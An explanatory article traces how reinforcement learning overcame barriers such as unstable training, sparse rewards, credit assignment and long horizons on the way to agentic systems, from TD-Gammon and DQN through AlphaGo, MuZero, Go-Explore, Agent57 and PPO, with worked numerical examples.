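# How machine learning overcame the technical barriers to agentic systems, and whether practical skill drives their deployment

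## What makes a system more agentic, and what stood in the way

An agentic system is a computer program that pursues a goal with little instruction on how to reach it, acts without a person in between, and plans over many steps. A program that learns to win at chess from only the results of its games is agentic to some extent. So is a language model that receives a bug report, searches the code, edits files and runs the tests until they pass. Both come from machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve through data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Over three decades, machine learning systems went from mastering one board game to working for hours on loosely specified tasks, and researchers had to overcome a technical obstacle at each stage. Meanwhile, companies deployed more and more of these systems. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic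 Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued that companies did so because the systems' skills had become practical.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists define agency differently. Chan and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics, and the more of these a system has, particularly in combination, the more agentic it is.

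- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal although its operators or designers never spelled out the way to it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or stepping in.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it for one particular, measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

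A literature review is one example. Someone who uses a search engine types the queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, follows the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would do the searching and compiling itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that could browse the web, already did this to some extent. The user does less work but loses some control, because the system picks the relevant papers.

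With the "as if" in the third definition, Chan and colleagues describe behaviour and make no claim about consciousness or experience. They also insist that people remain responsible for harm. They separate agency from autonomy, the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they conclude that these robots lack agency because they repeat a procedure that engineers fixed in advance. Since the definition treats agency as a matter of degree, it would be more consistent to say that the robots have very little agency.

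There is no formula for weighing the four characteristics against each other, so two systems that are strong on different ones have no clear ranking. A Go program plans many moves ahead to win without being told how, yet its moves change nothing outside the game. Games therefore let researchers work on planning and underspecification long before anyone had to trust a machine with actions that had real consequences.

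### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, is the part of machine learning that aims most directly at such systems. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out its standard form. At each discrete time step, the system receives an observation of its environment, such as a game, a simulator or a web browser, and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is a complete attempt, from first observation to final result.

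Underspecification is built into reinforcement learning, because the reward specifies the goal but not how to reach it. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. If it were also rewarded for taking pieces, it might find a way to take them and still lose the game.

Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones shrunk. Write g for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards that follow an action:

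G = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

Discounting multiplies a reward k steps ahead by g^(k−1). One of the textbook's exercises shows why this is useful. A robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, every escape is worth exactly 1, however long it takes, so the robot never gets any faster. With g = 0.99, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.91 and one on the hundredth is worth 0.37, so a faster escape earns more reward.

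The same sum shows how far ahead a given discount factor reaches. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the return is S = 1 + g + g² + …, and multiplying by g gives gS = S − 1, so S = 1/(1 − g). The discounted total therefore equals the reward from 1/(1 − g) steps at full value, a number researchers call the effective horizon. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At g = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight.

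| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.90 |

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on OpenAI's system for playing a team video game, uses the same formula to give the horizon in playing time. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so a discount factor of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about three minutes, in a game that can run for tens of thousands of steps.

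### Why not look further ahead?

Training on long tasks tends to get worse when the discount factor is very close to 1 or when rewards aren't discounted at all, even though long tasks seem to call for these settings. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) compared factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 on three reasoning tasks that lasted up to about 2,000 steps. Lower factors gave better final performance on all three, although a factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to a reward a thousand steps away.

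Noise is a large part of the reason. The same action in the same situation can lead to very different futures, so the returns used in training vary widely, and returns over longer horizons are harder to predict. Discounting reduces this variation but, according to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), introduces bias, because the system now optimizes something other than what its designers wanted. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 on Atari video games, which made the horizon ten times longer, but they needed an extra term in the training objective to keep learning stable.

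A horizon that is too short also seems to hurt performance, though the evidence is thinner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an RL system with an effective horizon of 100 steps adjusted the settings of a search algorithm as the algorithm ran. It matched a strong reference policy on problems that took about 67 steps but fell 8% short on larger ones that took about 150. The larger problems may simply have been harder, so this result is only suggestive.

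A high discount factor does not by itself give a task a long horizon. If every action is rewarded immediately, the horizon is short whatever the discount factor, so *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) treats the discount factor as only an upper limit on a task's horizon.

These problems are not fully solved. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) still reports trouble when researchers raise the discount factor in systems that learn from other policies' data. Each estimate of future reward depends on the next estimate, so errors build up along the chain. Lowering the factor does not solve the problem when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Recent methods instead try to cover the same stretch of time with fewer decisions.

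### Turning results into behaviour

The policy-gradient method is the most direct way to use a return to change what a neural network does. The system runs its current policy and records what happens. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by a high return become more probable and actions followed by a low return become less probable, as Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* explains.

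A return is high or low only relative to a baseline. *Part 3*, an OpenAI lesson on policy optimization, subtracts a baseline from the return, usually a second network's forecast of the return from that situation. The difference between what an action brings and what the policy brings on average is the action's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the action's probability. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, a loss gives 0, and the forecast before a move is 0.3. A win then raises the move's probability with weight 0.7, and a loss lowers it with weight 0.3. A result that matches the forecast changes nothing. The lesson also drops all rewards from before the action, since the action cannot have caused them. Both changes make each sample less noisy without altering the average direction of the update. This matters because a noisy estimate takes many more rollouts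 to average out.

This simple rule has two weak points, and the first appears when success is rare. A new policy that never reaches the goal receives zero reward every time, so the forecast settles at zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The system needs to explore, which means trying actions of unknown value to find reward, but exploring without guidance works badly when a reward requires a long, exact sequence of actions. Pohlen and colleagues eased the problem on Atari by using recordings of human play to lead the system toward rewarding situations.

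The other weak point is credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions caused a later success or failure. In its crudest form, the rule treats every action in a rollout alike, which is tolerable when rollouts are short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a tool call or a response from the environment. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the model makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sound later actions take the same penalty. Scoring each step separately can reduce this problem, but the scores are noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to manage this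 trade-off by mixing step-level and whole-rollout scores for each decision.

With enough rollouts, averaging often reveals which moves are useful, because they appear more frequently in successes than in failures. In that sense, credit assignment is a problem of collecting enough rollouts. But long tasks make each rollout slow as well as uninformative, and a single rollout in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* could take up to two hours.

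### What pretraining adds

A policy that starts from random weights has to discover everything through its own attempts. Developers can avoid this with pretraining, which means first training a large network on broad data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To do this well, it has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts, code and how people solve problems. Developers can then adapt the pretrained network, known as a foundation model, to many tasks.

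Pretraining helps RL because trial and error works only if the model succeeds some of the time, as Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) points out. A pretrained model that solves one problem in twenty gives the policy gradient a success to reinforce, whereas a random network would fail all twenty.

Pretraining is a form of imitation, though, and imitation has a weakness that Stéphane Ross ran into around 2009, when he trained a network to copy his play in a kart-racing game. Ross drove well, so his recordings mostly showed the middle of the road. Whenever the network drifted a little, it met situations that the recordings hardly covered, made a worse mistake, and soon left the track. To remedy this, he let the network drive while he supplied the correct steering for the positions it got into. This does not carry over to language models,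 Understanding AI notes, because they can go wrong in far more ways than human teachers could correct one by one, so the feedback has to come from a machine.

### The barriers

By the time Chan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, researchers had overcome some of the difficulties on the way to more agentic systems, while capable action over long time horizons was still on the authors' list of open problems. The main barriers were these:

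- Learning with neural networks was unstable, because a policy generates its own training data and the value forecasts serve as targets for one another, so every update changes what the next one learns from.
- Sparse reward left many systems with nothing to learn from, since their exploration never reached a success.
- Credit assignment grew harder as tasks grew longer, with one final result to divide among hundreds or thousands of decisions.
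- Experience was costly, and even fast simulators had to supply it in enormous amounts.
- Systems were narrow, so that skill in one game brought little or none in the next and training began again from the start.
- RL needs a reward that a computer can calculate, which is easy for a game of Go and hard for a legal brief.
- Errors accumulate over a long run of steps, so even a system that is nearly always right at each step may seldom reach the end.

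## 1992 to 2015: neural networks learn to act from raw input

Researchers first had great success combining neural networks with trial-and-error learning in the early 1990s, in backgammon. Getting similar results across many games took about twenty more years, mainly because training was unstable.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Conventional game programs search through possible continuations, which works poorly in backgammon. Two dice can land in 21 distinct ways, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so a program faces several hundred continuations for every turn it looks ahead, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Tesauro (1995) explained in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that this ruled out deep search, so the program had to judge positions well. TD-Gammon used a neural network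 to estimate each side's chances. It scored the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the best score.

The training method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts each forecast toward the one that follows it. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning, then 60% one move later. Training raises the 50% forecast a little and also raises the forecasts before it, by amounts that shrink with each step back. If the shrinking factor, lambda, is 0.7, the forecast just before the 50% one gets 70% of the correction, and the one before that gets 49%. At the end of the game, the method adjusts the last forecast toward the actual result. Over many games, information about who won spreads back to the moves that mattered, which is how the method handles credit assignment.

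The network began with random weights, so it played terribly at first, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal human play. But it learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a network given only the number of checkers at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features representing expert concepts. The strongest versions of TD-Gammon added those features to the raw input and surpassed all previous backgammon programs.

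In late 1991, version 1.0 of the backgammon program TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1, which had trained for longer and searched a little way ahead, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

Tesauro saw several reasons why backgammon was unusually favourable:

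- The dice forced the program into varied positions. Without them, a program that trains against itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself, as earlier researchers had found in checkers and Go.
- Checkers move forward unless an opponent hits them, so even random games eventually ended and gave the network a result to learn from.
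- Small changes in a backgammon position usually change the odds of winning only slightly. In chess, they can turn a win into a loss.
- Simple rules, such as avoiding exposed checkers, already produce better play than a typical beginner's, and the network learned these first. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it.

Attempts to apply TD-Gammon's method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that many researchers concluded the method worked only in backgammon. The paper also describes TD-Gammon as superhuman, but Tesauro's match results put it slightly behind the best human players.

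### The Q-learning update

TD-Gammon could evaluate the position after each move because the rules of backgammon specify what a move does. A program that sees only the screen of a video game isn't given such rules. Q-learning avoids the problem by valuing actions instead of positions. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates are accurate, the program only has to pick the action with the highest value.

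After each step, Q-learning moves the old estimate toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) traces this rule to Watkins and Dayan's work of 1992. Write α for the learning rate, g for the discount factor, r for the reward and s′ for the next situation:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + g · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

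Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best next action has a value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the current estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, to 2.35.

The target uses the best next action even if the program tries something else. Q-learning can therefore learn about one policy from the behaviour of another, such as a policy that sometimes acts at random to explore. Researchers call this off-policy learning. In small problems, the program can keep a table with an entry for each pair of situation and action, and the entries converge to the correct values if it tries each pair often enough. Video games have far too many screens for a table, so the program needs a neural network that can generalize from screens it has seen to ones it hasn't.

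### Why learning can diverge

The trouble comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or network, so changing one estimate also changes others. Bootstrapping uses one estimate as part of the target for another. Off-policy data may contain some situations much more or less often than they would occur under the policy being learned.

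A simple example shows how value estimates can grow without limit. Situation A leads to situation B, B ends the task, and there is never any reward, so both values should be 0. The program has a single weight, w, and estimates A's value as w and B's as 2w. Suppose w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on the step from A to B moves A's value toward 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which raises w to 1.08. This also raises B's value and therefore the next target. Each repetition multiplies w by 1.08, so w reaches about 2,200 after 100 repetitions.

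Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth here:

- If the data contained the final step from B as often as the step from A, w would shrink toward 0, because each update at B multiplies it by 0.6.
- If the target were the actual return, which is 0, each update would reduce w by 10%.
- If A and B had separate table entries, A's value would settle at 0.9 times B's and stay there.

In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1996), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning converges when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the program learns from situations in proportion to how often it meets them. If it samples situations in any other proportions, there is some problem on which the estimates diverge. Leemon Baird had published a similar counterexample in 1995. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also found a nonlinear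 function that diverged, though they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave the same way.

TD-Gammon had used a neural network and bootstrapping, but it learned on-policy, from games that its current network was playing, which may have helped it avoid the problem. According to Mnih and colleagues, most researchers afterwards kept to weighted sums of features because these had better guarantees. This approach required people to design good features by hand.

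### The deep Q-network

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind returned to neural networks with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which played games from the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. DQN shrank each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four images, since a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving. A convolutional network, a type designed to detect patterns in images, then assigned a value to each available action. At first, DQN chose every action at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions fell to 10%, and the rest of the time DQN chose the action with the highest value.

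*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2015) identified three causes of instability. Consecutive screens are very similar, so the network keeps training on nearly the same example. A small change in the estimates can change the policy and therefore the training data. The estimates also move together with their targets, as in the example of A and B.

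Experience replay deals with the first two. The system stores its recent experience, up to a million frames, and trains on small random batches of it. Each batch mixes moments from many games, so its examples are much less alike. The stored experience also changes slowly when the policy changes. Without replay, a system that came to prefer moving left would train mostly on what happens on the left side of the screen, which could reinforce a mistake. Replay also lets the system learn from the same experience many times. But old experience comes from old policies, so replay requires off-policy learning, which is one of the ingredients of divergence.

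The target network, which the team added for the 2015 version, addresses the third cause. The system computes the targets from a copy of the main network and replaces that copy only after a set number of updates, so an update can no longer immediately raise its own target. In the example of A and B, keeping the copy fixed for 100 updates lets w rise to only about 1.8 instead of 2,200. But w rises again after each new copy, so the target network only slows the divergence in this example. Mnih and colleagues claimed only that it made divergence much less likely. In 2019, *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* still described such methods as successful but lacking theoretical support.

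### From seven games to 49

The 2013 system trained on seven games for 10 million frames each. The last column below shows its average scores, scaled so that random play is 0% and the human player is 100%. The human scores are medians after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN (2013) | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
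| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN's average scores beat those of earlier reinforcement learning methods on all seven games, even though those methods used hand-designed features. It did worst relative to the human player on games that Mnih and colleagues thought required longer-term strategy.

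In the 2015 study, the team trained the system on each of 49 games for 50 million frames, about 38 days of play. They used the same architecture, learning algorithm and settings for every game, and chose the settings using just five of the games. The system received the pixels, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left, but no information about what each action did. For a human comparison, a professional games tester played without sound after about two hours of practice on each game.

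DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored more than 75% of the tester's level, which the team counted as comparable to a human, so "human-level" in the title applies only to those games. The standard is also modest, since two hours of practice does not make the tester an expert. Space Invaders and Q\*bert, where the 2013 system had done badly, were now above the threshold, but Seaquest remained well below it.

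The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They trained versions with and without replay, and with and without the target network, for 10 million frames at three learning rates. In another test on five games, they replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer. Performance suffered when any of the three parts was missing. Replay was especially important, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports "a severe deterioration in performance" without it. The 2013 experiments are consistent with this, because that version had replay but no separate target network and still showed no divergence on any of its seven games.

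### New expectations and old limits

DQN gave researchers good reason to stop treating TD-Gammon as a special case. With DQN, a neural network could learn by trial and error without dice to vary its experience or experts to design its features, and the same method worked on boxing, shooting and racing games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still calls learning a policy from pixels a major achievement. Many later systems built on DQN, and by 2020 researchers had reported success on a set of 57 Atari games.

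The method was general, but the team trained a separate network for every game, so nothing that DQN learned in Pong helped it with Breakout. DQN also needed a lot of experience. Its 38 days of play were more than 450 times the tester's two hours of practice, although the tester already had a lifetime of experience of how objects move and what players usually have to do in games.

DQN also depended on frequent rewards. Its discount factor of 0.99 gave an effective horizon of 100 decisions, and it made a decision every four frames at 60 frames per second, so the horizon was under seven seconds of play. It still learned a fairly long strategy in Breakout, digging a tunnel through one side of the wall and sending the ball behind it to destroy many bricks. But it earned points along the way, because digging the tunnel also destroys bricks. Its lowest scores relative to the tester came on Montezuma's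 Revenge and Private Eye. Rewards in these games are so sparse that random exploration struggles to find a successful policy, as Hosu and Rebedea (2016) argued in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*.

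## 2016 to 2020: planning, sparse rewards and games of thousands of moves

DQN chose the action its network rated highest, without working through what might happen next. That was enough for Breakout but not for Go, where a good move may depend on a long sequence of replies. Other games posed different problems. Montezuma's Revenge rarely gives a reward, and a match of Dota 2, a team video game, requires about 20,000 decisions with much of the map hidden. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers overcame all three difficulties in games, though the work was very expensive.

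### Learning where to search

The obvious way to plan is to check every possible continuation. A game with b legal moves per turn and d turns has about b^d continuations. Chess has roughly 35 moves per turn and lasts roughly 80 turns, which gives more than 10¹²³ continuations. Go has roughly 250 moves per turn and lasts roughly 150 turns, which gives nearly 10³⁶⁰.

A program can cut the search short by estimating who is winning, or narrow it by considering only promising moves. Chess programs had long relied on hand-written estimates, but Go positions are so hard to judge that nobody had written a good one. The strongest Go programs instead played positions out to the end many times with quick, weak moves and counted the wins. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, had brought them to strong amateur level.

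DeepMind's AlphaGo used a policy network trained to suggest moves and a value network trained to estimate who would win (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The policy network first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It picked the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against its own earlier versions, and policy-gradient training made the moves from its wins more probable. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without using search.

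The value network then learned to predict the results of the improved copy's games against itself. The team's first attempt, training on complete human games, had failed because successive positions differ by a single stone but share a result. The network memorized games, and its error was 0.37 on new positions compared with 0.19 on familiar ones. The team fixed this by taking one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which brought the errors to 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on familiar ones.

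### One step of the search

AlphaGo explores by running many simulations from the current position. Each one follows a path through the tree of continuations examined so far. At every position on the path, the program selects the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 16 simulations:

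| Move | Q | P | N | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The simulation selects B, even though A has the better average, because the search has hardly tried B. It keeps selecting moves this way until it reaches the edge of the tree. There the program adds the new position, and the policy network assigns a probability to each legal reply.

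AlphaGo evaluates the new position in two ways. Suppose the value network gives 0.2 and a quick playout to the end of the game results in a win, which counts as 1. AlphaGo weights the two equally and gets 0.6, which it then includes in the average of every move that led to the position. B now has four visits and an average of 0.19, so its score rises to 0.43 and the next simulation follows B again. If the playout had ended in a loss, the evaluation would have been −0.4, B's score would have dropped to 0.18, and the search would have returned to A.

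When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A high average from only a few visits could be luck.

The version that combined the value network with playouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. The network that imitated humans worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger player trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because humans consider a wider range of good moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

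AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs on a single machine. A larger version, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

### AlphaZero: no human games

A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, started from random weights and used a single network for both move probabilities and position values.

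AlphaZero could do without human teachers because search improves on the network that guides it. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.3, but after looking ahead, the search spends 480 of its 800 simulations on that move. Training then moves the network's probability toward 480/800, or 0.6. The next search starts from better suggestions and produces better targets in turn. The program minimizes this loss:

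loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of that result, π is the share of search simulations given to each move, and p is the network's probability for each move. The first term trains the forecasts and the second trains the move probabilities. The second term also eases credit assignment. Its target comes from a search of the particular position, so a loss does not directly penalize the sound moves made in that game.

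After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 GB of memory for stored positions, while AlphaZero used four of Google's specialized TPU chips, so the score reflects the hardware and settings as well as the methods. In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew two and lost eight against the champion program Elmo. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

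Silver and colleagues suggested that their Monte Carlo tree search suited neural networks because it averages many evaluations, whose errors tend to cancel out. Standard chess search instead assumes best play by both sides and passes a single position's evaluation up the tree, so one large error can decide the move.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But its developers trained a separate network for each game and needed 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games. The chess version learned from 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years to play at one game an hour, day and night.

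### MuZero: no rules

AlphaZero still needed the exact rules, because its search had to compute the position each move would produce. Few practical problems come with such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this requirement by learning its own model of each game.

Earlier learned models often tried to predict the next screen, pixel by pixel. That wastes effort on background details, and small errors build up as the program plans further ahead. MuZero instead has three connected functions:

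- The representation function turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and the probabilities of good moves.

A search can then follow imagined actions using only hidden states, without consulting the game. During training, the program feeds in five consecutive actions from real play and compares its predictions with the rewards received, the later results and the move probabilities from the search. Hidden states only have to support good predictions of the quantities that matter for planning, so they need not resemble the real board or screen.

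MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model still worked when the search ran about 100 times longer per move than in training. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous system, which learned without a model.

Search made much less difference in Atari than in Go, and gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. A trained MuZero played well even with one simulation, which means following its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, when they replaced their training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the system learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

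MuZero's model was deterministic, so it didn't account for chance, and the method didn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, despite its high median score across games.

### Why random action fails

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid full of traps. The player gets the first reward for picking up a key on the far side of the first room. To get there, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, reach another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to the key. The explorer loses a life after a bad fall or contact with the skull.

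Suppose the route consists of five manoeuvres, and random play has a 1 in 50 chance of completing each. It would then complete all five in a row about once in 312 million (50⁵) attempts. Random movement also covers little ground, because steps to the left and right largely cancel out. After 100 random steps, a walker is typically about ten steps from the start.

Until an agent first succeeds, training has no success to reinforce. Search doesn't help either if the model's training data contains no rewards, because the model can't learn to predict them. A human player, by contrast, recognizes a key, a ladder and a dangerous skull before scoring any points.

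### Paying for novelty

One remedy is to give the system an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. If it has visited a situation N times, the bonus might be 1/√N, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. This rewards the system for leaving the familiar part of the room, even if the game gives no points for it. But exact counts are useless in a video game, because a change in the skull's position or in a single pixel can make almost every screen unique.

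In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind introduced pseudo-counts, which extend counting to screens that are similar but not identical. A statistical model estimates how probable a screen is, learns from that screen once, and estimates its probability again. If the first estimate is p and the second is q, the pseudo-count is

N = p(1 − q) / (q − p)

This formula gives the true count when the model only records how often each screen has appeared. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1 and the bonus is large. If it rises only to 0.0102, the pseudo-count is about 50, because the model had little left to learn from the screen.

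Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, computes the bonus without estimating probabilities. It trains one network to reproduce the output of another, whose random weights never change. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens than on screens like those it has trained on, so the size of the error can serve as the bonus.

Copying a random network avoids a problem with some earlier curiosity methods, which rewarded a system for reaching screens it had failed to predict. Such a system can collect bonuses forever by watching something inherently unpredictable, such as television static. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so its output has no randomness to keep the error high. With this bonus, a system beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's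 internal state.

### Going back before exploring

Novelty bonuses shrink as a system collects them, so the system may leave a promising corridor half explored, use up the nearby bonuses and then have no incentive to return. Even if it tries to return, its exploratory actions may kill it on the way.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber released in 2018, separates returning to a known point in the game from exploring beyond it. The program shrinks screens until similar ones look the same, groups matching screens into cells, and stores a route to each cell it reaches. It then picks a stored cell, restores the game to that exact point and tries random actions from there. If these lead to a new cell, or to a known cell by a better route, it stores the new route.

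In the five-manoeuvre example, a program that always resumes from its furthest point needs about 50 attempts for each manoeuvre, or around 250 in total instead of 312 million. Hosu and Rebedea had started training from checkpoints in human play, but Go-Explore found its own checkpoints. It averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

Its stored routes were initially just lists of actions, which fail as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. The team then trained a network to follow the best routes despite random disturbances. The larger limitation was that the method relied on restoring the game to an earlier state, and nobody can do that exactly with a robot and its surroundings. A 2021 version could also return to a cell by using a learned policy to play its way there.

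### All 57 Atari games

*Agent57* (2020) presented the first system to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 Atari games. This was difficult because the games require different behaviour. Montezuma's Revenge requires long exploration, while constantly searching for novelty distracts a system in a game that gives points steadily. Skiing adds the penalties for missed gates at the finish, so a system with a short horizon can't connect a missed gate to its penalty.

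DeepMind's Agent57 therefore learned a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and weight on novelty bonuses. A selection rule favored the policies that had recently scored well but still tried the others. The system could explore widely at first and then focus on scoring, or give more weight to distant rewards in games where rewards came late. On Seaquest, where the 2013 version of DQN averaged 1,705 points, *Agent57* reports a score of about a million.

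Agent57 reached its final scores after 90 billion frames per game, or about 47 years of continuous play. On Alien, it averaged 3,094 points after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced a successor that needed far fewer frames.

### Keeping updates small

Dota 2 posed different problems. Two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base, in matches that last around 45 minutes. Players see only the area near their own units and buildings. A player has 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step, depending on the character, so a search tree like AlphaGo's would become too large to search almost immediately.

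OpenAI trained its system for the game, OpenAI Five, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced in 2017. The system used no tree search. In ordinary policy-gradient training, one large update can badly damage the policy, which then generates the data for the next update. PPO removes the incentive for large changes to the policy.

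For each action in the data, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Call this ratio r, and let A be the action's advantage. With a clip value of 0.2, as in OpenAI Five, training maximizes the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where "clip" replaces anything below 0.8 with 0.8 and anything above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, after which there is nothing more to gain. If the action turned out badly, the incentive to lower its probability ends at 0.08.

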